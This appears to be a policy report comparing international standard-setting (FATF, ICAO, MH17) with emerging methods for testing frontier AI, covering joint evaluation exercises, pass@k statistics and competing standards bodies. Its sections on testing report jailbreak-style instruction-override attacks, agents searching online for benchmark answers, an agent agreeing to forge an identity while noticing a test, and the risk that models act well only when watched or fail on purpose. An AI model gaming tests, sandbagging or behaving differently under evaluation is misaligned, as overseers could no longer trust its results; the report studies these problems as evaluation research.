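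The size of the financial effect is also disputed. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), written for the International Monetary Fund, covers 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. It used machine learning to choose which other economic factors to control for, and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. This is a very large effect, and a country with bad financial controls may also be losing investors for other reasons. By contrast, *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) found no general fall in capital flows to listed jurisdictions.

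Passing a law is also easier than making people follow it. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to firms in 182 countries whose business is setting up companies for clients. They posed as customers who wanted to hide their identity, which FATF's standards are meant to prevent. Nearly half of the replies contained no request for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The study measured email replies rather than completed incorporations, but the pattern fits the idea that small jurisdictions comply because they fear being put on the list, while powerful ones have less to fear.

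### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a Russian-made missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands, which had lost many citizens, brought a case against Russia before the ICAO Council in March 2022. They relied on Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

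In May 2025 the Council upheld the claims and found that Russia had failed to meet its obligations. It had never before decided the merits of a dispute between member states. Russia, which had walked out of the proceedings a year earlier, rejected the result. The two governments wanted the Council to order Russia to negotiate over reparations, but in September 2025 Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice. Under Article 86 of the Convention, an appeal suspends a decision of this kind until the court rules.

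Even a final ruling against Russia would have little effect on it. If Russia defied the ruling, the Assembly could suspend its vote, but Russia had already lost its seat on the Council in 2022. Other states also had little access left to take away, because the EU, the United States and others had closed their airspace to Russian airlines in early 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. When the EU banned Russian airlines by adding them to its safety list that April, they were already unable to fly there.

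The kind of pressure that works on aviation authorities is also poorly suited to this case. Mexico can hire inspectors and get its rating back, but Russia can't undo the attack, and it denies responsibility. ICAO can't make Russia pay compensation, though the finding still has some value to the victims' families and would support a claim if a future Russian government were willing to discuss one.

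### When weak central enforcement is enough

An international body with few powers can get a state to follow its rules if outsiders can see violations, the state values access to a large market, and that market's government is willing to withhold it. All three conditions held when the FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in 2021. FAA inspectors could examine Mexico's aviation authority, Mexican airlines wanted more US routes, and the US government was prepared to block them. Mexico reformed its aviation law and regained its rating in 2023.

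Russia has responded to this kind of pressure too. FATF put it on its first list of uncooperative jurisdictions in June 2000. Russia passed a law against money laundering in 2001, came off the list in 2002 and became a member in 2003. It wanted better access to foreign banks and FATF membership, and it could get both by changing its laws. Over MH17, by contrast, it would have to admit responsibility for 298 deaths, with no prospect that admission alone would reopen Western airspace.

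The willingness of large markets is probably the least reliable condition. A government may overlook an ally's faults, or find faults in a country whose airlines compete with its own. The person who estimated Mexico's market loss for Courthouse News thought it was intentional. An outside standard and published criteria make such abuse easier to spot, but the FAA still decides for itself whether a country meets ICAO's rules. The United States also faces little of this pressure itself, since few governments would ban American airlines however badly the FAA did in an audit.

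Losing market access also cannot give a weak regulator the inspectors and money it lacks. In 2024 the average score for resolving safety issues was 35.68 per cent in ICAO's West and Central African region, about half the 70.46 per cent in its European and North Atlantic region. ICAO found that 45 per cent of states could not ensure that their authorities attracted and kept enough qualified staff, partly because industry pays better. A ban may persuade a government to spend more on its regulator if it has the money. If the government lacks the money, the ban protects foreign passengers, but the country's own travellers still fly on the same airlines.

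## What a common testing method for frontier AI must specify

ICAO can compare two countries because its auditors ask both the same protocol questions and mark the answers the same way. AI laboratories do not yet have a fully equivalent method. In late 2024, teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same set of school maths problems. Singapore's first score was 89.9 per cent, and the American score was 96.4 per cent.

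The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. Their programs differed in how they extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much working they allowed the model to write. After the teams aligned these details, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). This group of government testing bodies ran the exercise and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

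Britain scored 94.8. If the teams' stated margins are standard errors, the remaining 1.6-point gap between Britain and the United States is about twice a typical chance difference. Only the American and Singaporean teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples, which may explain the gap. This was also an easy case, because each question had one right answer and anyone could download the model.

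### What two laboratories have to agree on

Two laboratories can compare results only if their method settles at least eight things.

| Element | What the method has to fix |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, hosting company, any compression, safeguards on or off |
| Tools and software | What the model can use, and the program that passes it instructions and results |
| Elicitation | Prompts, worked examples, time or computing budget, rules for tuning |
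| Attempts | Number per task, and whether the score is the average or the best |
| Scoring | Who or what marks the answers, and by which criteria |
| Contamination | How to check whether the model has seen or looked up the answers |
| Uncertainty | Number of tasks, and how to calculate the margin of error |
| Reporting | Settings, full logs, failed runs and changes made along the way |

A model's name does not fully identify the system. Several companies may host the same model, and some compress it to save memory, while others limit how much text it can take in. These versions can differ materially in what they can do, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance completed in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

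Elicitation is harder to standardize. The American, British and Singaporean teams also gave Llama SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions can't be answered from the passage. This time they deliberately wrote different prompts. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team told the model to reason step by step, spent extra time refining detailed instructions and got 82.7. The teams had given the same model different amounts of help, and none of them had made a mistake.

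A common method could fix either the prompt or the effort spent on tuning. A fixed prompt is easy to copy, but it favours models that happen to suit it. With fixed effort, each laboratory gets the same number of hours and the same tuning rules, and may end up with a different prompt for each model. The Network advises keeping the scoring identical in every case but letting prompts and settings vary when the aim is to learn what a model can do. Fixed effort is better for testing dangerous capabilities, since an attacker won't stop at the first prompt that fails.

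However, more reasoning effort does not always produce a better score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) reported 21,730 runs of AI agents, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. In most comparisons, letting the model reason for longer reduced its accuracy, contrary to the general rule in the Network's guidance. Evaluators looking for a model's best performance should therefore try several settings, not just the highest.

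### Ten attempts at the same task

Suppose a test consists of 50 hacking tasks, and a government treats a model as dangerous if it solves half of them. The model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each task in a single attempt. One laboratory allows one attempt per task and reports a score of about 10 per cent.

A second laboratory allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds, a measure called pass@10. Each attempt has a 0.9 chance of failing, so if the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. The model therefore succeeds at least once about 65 per cent of the time. The same model doing the same tasks is far below the danger threshold in the first laboratory and well above it in the second. The score crosses 50 per cent at the seventh attempt, rising from 47 to 52 per cent.

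The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the threat. A criminal who can probe a company's website unnoticed can try as often as the budget permits, but one who sets off an alarm at the first failure gets only one attempt. The number also depends on whether the attacker can tell which attempt worked. A hacker knows at once whether a break-in has succeeded, but an amateur with ten recipes for a pathogen may not know which one is correct, so pass@10 would overstate the danger in that case.

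A score of 65 per cent is also the highest possible for a model that averages 10 per cent, and the model reaches it only if every task is equally hard for it. If the model always solves five of the 50 tasks and never solves the other 45, it still averages 10 per cent, but its score after ten attempts is also 10 per cent. Real tests fall between these extremes. In the Network's exercise of July 2025, two models each made ten attempts at 79 hacking tasks. One model solved 49 per cent of the tasks on some attempts but not others, and for the other model the share was 57 per cent.

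Chance also adds error, because the 50 tasks are only a sample of those the test could have included. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* tasks is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For the second laboratory this is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 50), or about 6.7 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side, from 52 to 78 per cent. If the model solves five tasks at the first laboratory, a formula better suited to low scores gives an interval of about 4 to 21 per cent. The intervals do not overlap, so the laboratories' disagreement comes from the method, and adding tasks would not remove it.

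Near the threshold, chance matters much more. A model with a true score of 52 per cent, as in the seven-attempt case, would score below 50 per cent on about a third of such tests. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks, or 200 instead of 50. Extra attempts at the same tasks help less. In the July 2025 exercise, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, probably because most of the remaining uncertainty came from the limited number of tasks.

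The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has applied more complex statistical models to results from 22 frontier AI models on three benchmarks. In many cases, these methods gave more precise margins of error than current techniques.

### The Network's three joint exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maths, reading, general knowledge | Refusing harmful requests | Agents: fraud and data leaks; hacking |
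| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Two in each half, unnamed |
| Languages | 14 for general knowledge | 10 | 9 for fraud and data leaks |
| Material | Three public benchmarks | More than 6,000 newly translated prompts | 156 fraud and leak tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |
| Participants | United States, Britain and Singapore ran the tests | Australia, Britain, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea | The same nine |
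| Main results | Maths 94.8 to 96.4% after correction; reading 73.3 to 82.7 | Acceptable answers: 85.1% and 73.7% | Safe handling: about 46% and 23%; hacking: 57 to 68% on one set, 8 to 11% on the other |

The United States helped lead the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the other two. In the general-knowledge test, which the American team ran alone, Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The team had given it worked examples only in English, so part of the gap may come from how the test was set up.

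In the second exercise, the Network tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported that safeguards in other languages were usually a little weaker, with some large exceptions. Japan's team found that attacks designed to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. Most of the results come from a single run with few human markers per language, so small differences are not reliable.

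The exercise also compared human markers with an AI model acting as judge. They disagreed on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers, the highest rate of any language. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the human markers found 81 unacceptable, while the AI judge rejected only 41 of those and no others. The tested model's rate of acceptable answers was therefore about 80 per cent by human marking and 90 per cent by the AI judge's. The real disagreement could be larger, because the Japanese markers could see the AI judge's verdicts before giving their own.

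Human markers also disagreed with each other. Given similar answers about disabling copyright protection, a French marker thought the instructions were detailed enough to use and an English-language marker did not. The Canadian team pointed out that T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a prompt about *The Waste Land* meant to test misuse did not do so under Canadian law. The Malay translation changed a request to "forge" someone's handwriting into a request to "copy" it. An international test therefore has to specify more than its English wording, and the right answer to some questions depends on the country.

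### Testing agents in July 2025

The Network's third exercise focused on agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the main aim as improving test methods, not ranking models.

Singapore led the half on fraud and data leaks, in which the agents had simulated tools for jobs such as sending email or moving money. Some tasks were plainly criminal, and others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a password in a file of draft social media posts. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower pass rates than in the February exercise and suggests that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots.

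These scores are poor evidence for that, though it may well be true. The two exercises used different models and topics, as Seah and colleagues acknowledge. On some tasks an agent also failed if it could not use the tools, and in English about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks ended in execution failures. The pass rate therefore counts both unsafe behaviour and incompetence as failures, so a more capable model could score better without being more cautious.

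AI judges did worse here than in the February exercise. According to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the two AI judges disagreed with human markers on about 23 and 28 per cent of cases on average. For most languages they were more lenient than the humans. When an agent started on a criminal task and then paused to ask a question, humans failed it for starting, but some AI judges passed it because it hadn't finished the task.

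In the hacking half of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two openly available models on two public sets of puzzles, Intercode and Cybench. The choice of puzzles affected the result more than anything else the teams varied. The better model succeeded in 67.5 per cent of its attempts on Intercode and 10.5 per cent on Cybench, so a claim that it "solves two-thirds of hacking tasks" would be meaningless without the name of the test.

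When the teams raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, from 0.55 to 1.15, the better model's average Intercode score fell by about 39 per cent, while the other model was largely unaffected. (The British summary reverses the two models.) Doubling the computing budget for each attempt produced almost no extra successes. That may not hold for stronger models, and the Network's later guidance cites British research in which bigger budgets did raise success rates on hacking tasks. Laboratories will have to find a suitable budget again for each generation of models.

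Faulty tests caused some of the failures. One puzzle's instructions referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" that was actually named "encrypt.py", which caused four of one model's ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of missing files, broken connections and similar faults in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. The agents could have worked around many of these faults, but in a test for dangerous capabilities, any fault that stops a model makes it look safer than it is.

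### What the Network agreed in San Diego

Members of the Network met researchers and companies in San Diego in December 2025. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement:

- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it.
- They should publish their methods and choices so that others can repeat the test.
- Test conditions should match the purpose, whether that is to find a model's best performance or its ordinary performance.
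- Even evaluators with little money should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts.
- Reports should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Results should include uncertainty estimates and come from realistic conditions.
- Tests should take account of different languages and cultures.

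These principles are sensible, but they do not amount to a method. The three teams that got 73, 78 and 83 on the same reading test could have followed all eight and still got those scores, though their reports would have made the reasons clear. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary".

The participants did not settle whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what evaluators should do first when money is short, or how much evaluators should publish about dangerous capabilities. They also disagreed about how flexible report templates should be, and had no settled way to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

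### The guidance of July 2026

The Network completed its first best-practice document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document is much more specific than the San Diego list. It recommends that evaluators run several trials per question, report margins of error, keep full logs, and record the model version, hosting company and settings. They should also check any AI judge against human marking on a representative sample, start with small runs to find bugs, and investigate if their results differ substantially from published ones.

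The guidance's most precise advice is about tuning. An evaluator who improves a prompt on the same questions that produce the final score will overstate what the model can do, so the guidance divides the questions into three separate groups: two to five questions for exploration, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the total for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final result.

This works well for a benchmark with thousands of questions, but badly for the 50 hacking tasks in the earlier example, because only 10 to 15 would remain for the final result. With 15 tasks, a score of 65 per cent has a margin of about 24 points either way, so the test could no longer show whether the model was above the 50 per cent threshold. The Network notes that the number of questions in each group matters more than the percentages. But realistic tasks for agents are expensive to write, and evaluators will often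 have too few for both careful tuning and a precise result.

The guidance covers automated tests of models with existing question sets. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of a model's tendencies, expert assessment and studies of how much a model helps human users. It does not explain how to build a new test or interpret a result, and it does not define the level at which a model becomes dangerous. It therefore omits most of what a government would want to know before deciding whether a frontier model was safe to release.

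The guidance also leaves out agents, although the Network says that many of its practices apply to them. Evaluators still have to work out how to measure an agent's reliability across runs, design the software around it, and set up an isolated environment that is safe and realistic. The guidance refers readers to other documents on these problems, including a NIST draft and a protocol from METR, a research group that tests AI agents.

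According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the next round of work will pay particular attention to agents. Members have published their own papers on three of the San Diego questions. Singapore's covers testing whole systems. Canada's argues for as much openness as possible while withholding details such as biological or cyber test questions. France's advises evaluators with little money to work out first which result would change a decision, and begin with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

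### Procedure, test set and pass mark

Governments that want "a common standard" for testing AI could mean any of three things: a common procedure for how laboratories run and report a test, a common test set of questions or tasks, or a common pass mark. A pass mark is the score that triggers a consequence, such as extra safeguards or a delayed release.

Procedures for automated question-and-answer tests are the closest to ready. In the first exercise, comparing code closed most of the gap in the maths scores, and the July 2026 guidance already covers most of the details that caused trouble. But even this work is at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced the draft the Network built on, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A comment on that draft from Princeton University argued that evaluators should measure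 reliability as well as accuracy.

Procedures for testing agents need at least one more round of joint tests. In the next exercise, several laboratories should independently test the same agent on the same tasks and then explain every difference in their results, as the three teams did with school maths. In the hacking exercise, the laboratories mostly divided the variations between them. This is an efficient way to study settings, but it provides less evidence about whether a second laboratory would get the same answer.

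A permanent common test set looks like a mistake at this stage. Intercode and Cybench gave completely different impressions of the same model, and nobody has shown which better predicts real attacks. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) cites audits that found frequent flaws in widely used agent benchmarks, including marking programs that miss errors, test software that agents can exploit, and missing statistical tests. Such flaws in a common set would affect every laboratory that used it.

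The evidence for a common pass mark is weakest of all. A score depends on the tasks, the number of attempts and the elicitation method, so a pass mark means little until these are fixed. ICAO had this problem when it set Level 4 as the minimum language proficiency for pilots without a common test. Even with a perfect test, governments would have to agree on how much risk to accept.

### Tests that leak, go stale or give themselves away

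Critics have a good argument that AI changes too quickly for standardized tests. The Network's members acknowledged that the maths and reading tests in their first exercise were probably saturated, meaning strong models all scored too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them. Questions also leak into training data, and an agent with internet access can look for the answers. Narayanan found agents searching for the benchmark online instead of solving the task.

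The usual reply is that laboratories can keep the procedure and change the questions, as exam boards do every year. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a similar programme, begun in August 2026, that tests models on hidden data. It started with image analysis in three fields, including quantum science, so it provides little evidence yet about dangerous capabilities. Participation is voluntary, and NIST has warned against reading too much into early results, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST has also drafted a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests. The draft standardises how to build a test but leaves its content open.

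If a test uses a new set of questions each year, this year's set may be harder than last year's. Laboratories can check by running the same reference model on both. If it scores 40 per cent on the old set and 30 per cent on the new one, the new set is harder, and they can allow for that. They need a copy of the reference model on their own computers, since a company can alter or withdraw a model that it hosts. Hidden questions make a test harder for outsiders to criticise. People found the wrong filename in the hacking exercise because they could compare the task with the agent's transcript. If only one government held the questions, others would have to take its word that the tasks worked.

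Changing the questions deals fairly well with staleness and reduces leaks, but it does much less about models that realise they are being tested. In the fraud exercise, agents realised this at least seven times in English alone. One agreed to create a fake identity and submit an official application with it, but cautioned that people should use "such simulations responsibly". Many of these cases were due to unrealistic tools, such as a simulated search of the software site GitHub that did not accept the site's usual commands. More realistic tools should help, though some agents seemed to notice the simulation without any such clue.

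The July 2026 guidance asks evaluators to report any sign that a model has recognised a test and to discuss how this might affect the result. It also cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers do not yet have a good way to measure that. The problem is worst for tests of what a model tends to do, because a model could behave well only when it suspects it is being tested. Capability tests are less affected because a model cannot fake a skill it lacks, though it could hide one by failing on purpose. Until evaluators can detect recognition that a model does not mention, bad behaviour in a test will be much stronger evidence than good behaviour.

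## Which bodies are now setting frontier testing methods

Several organisations are writing, or plan to write, methods for testing frontier AI. None of those in the table below can both test unreleased models and require developers to use its methods.

| Body | Who belongs | Access to unreleased models | Output on testing | Duty to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Ten government testing bodies | Only through its members | Three joint exercises and one guidance document | None |
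| AI Security Institute (AISI) | British government staff | Yes, when developers agree | Test results, software and a plan for best practice | None |
| US centre for AI standards (CAISSI) | US Commerce Department staff | Yes, when developers agree | Evaluations, which it has stopped publishing | None |
| ISO and IEC's joint AI committee, SC 42 | National standards institutes | None of its own | General standards on managing and testing AI | None, unless a law or contract cites them |
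| Appia Foundation | OpenAI and other founders | None announced | Planned criteria for assessors | None |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Probably the founders' own models | None yet | Not settled |

The European Commission, whose AI Office belongs to the Network, comes closest to having both. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can demand the access they need. It may do this when a developer's documents don't show whether the developer complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks. But the Act doesn't have the Commission routinely test every model before release, and the Commission has no harmonised European test method to apply.

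### A network of ten testing bodies

The Network began in November 2024. Its members are the testing bodies of Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. At the San Diego meeting in December 2025, Britain became coordinator and the group dropped "safety" from its name. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* attributes the name change to a longer-term emphasis on rigorous, comparable measurement rather than a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks.

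That explanation is probably incomplete. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. A name that emphasized measurement probably made it easier for American officials to stay in the Network. The new name required little change to the Network's work, since its joint exercises had been about measurement from the start.

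China is not a member of the Network, though it has its own institute. Germany, Brazil and Israel also have institutes, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. The article warns that companies could face overlapping tests if every government develops competing standards. The Network's members can test any publicly downloadable Chinese model, but the Network gives them no way to see it before release or to compare results with the Chinese government.

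The Network has no laboratory of its own. Every model it has named in its joint exercises was available for anyone to download, which made the tests easy to repeat. But many of the strongest models run only on their developers' computers, where the developer controls the version, the safeguards and the logs. A method that worked well on Llama may need changes before two governments can use it on a model that neither can download.

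UK AISI describes the Network's July 2026 guidance as support for third-party evaluators, the firms and non-profits that test other organisations' models. The guidance is only advice, and a Network member that scores answers in its own way does not have to tell anyone, whereas a state that departs from an ICAO Standard must notify ICAO.

### Britain's institute depends on goodwill

Much of the practical experience behind the Network's work comes from Britain. AISI evaluated more than 30 advanced models in its first two years, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities and that safety non-profits around the world use its testing software.

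A government tester can also draw on secret information that a company lacks. For example, an official with access to intelligence on weapons programmes may be better able to judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen would help an attacker. This gives developers a reason to cooperate, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that its early access has been under threat.

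The AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its plans for standards in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026. The British prime minister had committed in September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. AISI intends to work with developers and others on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but it does not seek to mandate requirements.

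The plan's scope may matter more than its legal force. AISI argues that risks now emerge while developers are still building a model, and that several existing practices have not kept up. An evaluation just before release would miss an accident inside the company months earlier. To check for such accidents, outsiders would need to see unfinished models and internal systems, which developers are likely to guard more closely than a model they are about to sell.

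Fort argued in 2024 that government institutes were well placed to contribute to international standards because they had technical expertise, international contacts and the ability to bring people together. AISI's record supports the point about expertise. But AISI depends on developers' goodwill, which is a weakness in a standard-setter because an institute that writes demanding rules could lose access to the models it needs. The plan's voluntary approach reduces that danger but gives developers a great deal of influence over what counts as best practice.

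### The American centre under White House supervision

The US centre changed its name again in 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of NIST, whose draft guidance on automated tests was the starting point for the Network's document, the most detailed international text so far. The United States therefore had a large influence on that document, even though it did not take part in the second and third joint exercises.

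The centre has since become much less stable. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

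This secrecy especially hinders work on common methods. If CAISSI reports privately that a model solved 30 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, a laboratory in Tokyo can't check the prompts, repeat the test or find mistakes in the scoring. Some secrecy is justified, because details of a biological test could help an attacker. But the Canadian institute's proposal to publish methods and withhold only the sensitive questions would deal with most of those cases.

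The centre's independence is also in doubt. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, invited the White House's science and technology policy director, Michael Kratsios, and its national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to manage the centre jointly with him. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

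Critics worry that political officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others expect that closeness to the president will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but a loss of independence would be hard to repair, because foreign governments would have little reason to accept American results that they could not check and that the White House might have edited. The centre could address much of this concern by publishing its methods and logs again, whoever supervises its staff.

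### The joint committee of ISO and IEC

Unlike the Network, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, SC 42, has both the American and Chinese standards institutes as members. The American National Standards Institute runs the committee's secretariat.

SC 42's main work on testing is the ISO/IEC 42119 series, which includes an overview of how to test AI systems, a part on red teaming and a part on judging the quality of systems that generate text from prompts. The committee has also written requirements for the bodies that audit and certify how companies manage AI. Its documents tend to be general because they cover the whole field, from factory cameras to chatbots. Under a red-teaming standard of this kind, two laboratories could plan, record and report an attack in the same way, but each would still decide which attacks to try and for how long.

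The committee does not test models. It depends on experts sent by national institutes, some of whom come from developers. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* mentions that the company takes part in the committee and in half a dozen other standards groups. A large company can afford to send people to all of these groups, but a small country may struggle to send anyone.

SC 42 has a legal advantage because governments and buyers already know how to cite ISO/IEC standards, and trade law gives those standards some weight. It would be sensible for government institutes to develop a method on real models and for SC 42 to turn the stable parts into a formal standard. That standard could cover the number of attempts and the way of calculating uncertainty, but not the test questions, because they would be out of date before the committee finished voting.

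### China's proposed organisation

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters tentatively in the same city. Chinese officials emphasised helping developing countries and aligning national rules and technical standards more closely. In principle, many states outside the Network could join.

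The proposal described a forum for cooperation and contained no method for testing frontier models. China could supply some of the missing expertise, because it has leading developers and its own testing bodies, including CAICT, the institute behind much of the ITU's work on AI evaluation. But an organisation based in Shanghai would probably have trouble getting early access to American models. If it did write test methods, there would probably be two sets, one tried mainly on Chinese models and the other mainly on American ones.

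An action plan that China published on the same day also supported standards work in ISO, the IEC and the ITU. The outcome could therefore be less divided, with the new organisation training officials and promoting standards that other bodies have written. Many developing countries would probably find this more useful than another technical committee.

### What the companies are building

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit known for its work on open-source software, hosts the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found. OpenAI says Appia will turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria that outside assessors can use across the AI supply chain.

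Suppose a hospital buys a booking assistant from a small software firm, which built it on OpenAI's model and runs it in another company's data centre. At present, an assessor might have to examine all three companies from scratch. With common criteria, the assessor could reuse existing evidence about the model and the data centre and concentrate on the assistant. This process, called conformity assessment, works only as well as the underlying test methods, because an agreed reporting format would not improve a weak test of biological risks.

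OpenAI has also published advice on what third-party evaluations should disclose, including the system tested, its tools, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. The list overlaps heavily with what two laboratories need to agree on before they can compare scores. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published on 21 September 2026, called for national and international standards that complement each other, common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. OpenAI wants the United States to lead.

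Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a more ambitious body, based on an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. OpenAI confirmed the collaboration on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In July Hassabis called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. He thought industry would have to provide most of the money for skilled staff and the computing power that large tests require. CAISI's budget gives that view some support.

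Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

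Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. FINRA can fine or expel members, and expulsion can end a firm's business. The reported plan does not say what enforcement powers the Standards Authority would have. As things stand, an AI developer that left it after failing a test would lose only the customers or investors who cared about its membership.

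In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he supported guardrails but objected to who was writing them. The founders could answer that a standard for only the most capable models would leave most smaller companies alone. That answer holds as long as everyone treats the standard as a safety measure. If banks and ministries began to treat certification as a general mark of quality, a smaller developer might have to pay for tests that its largest competitors had designed around their own models. Giving seats to competitors and independent experts would help, as would publishing the methods for comment.

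### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading technology executives signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the developer xAI.

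The four steps in the accord are voluntary. Companies agree to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and should stop models from breaking into technical systems, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

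CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes the controls as voluntary safety standards, but the reported terms contain nothing that would let two laboratories run the same test. As with a management standard such as ISO 9001, each company designs its own controls and the auditor checks whether they work. Two companies could therefore both receive good audit reports after measuring the risk of cyberattacks in different ways.

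The government announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). By early November his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The accord leaves open whether its steps will later become laws.

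Its most useful effect on testing may be indirect. Six large companies have now promised to hire outside auditors, who will need standards to audit against. The auditors could use methods from the Network, Appia or the planned Standards Authority, but companies could then choose whichever method is least demanding.

### What two groups of governments have signed

Outside Washington, governments have backed common testing in two political texts. Neither is a treaty.

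| | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Paris Declaration on AI safety and security |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published on 21 September 2026 | Signed on 9 November 2026 |
| Signatories | Leaders or ministers of 20 countries, and the European Commission | Nine countries and nine companies |
| Tests before release | Calls for companies to include mandatory testing in their safety protocols | No general requirement; developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
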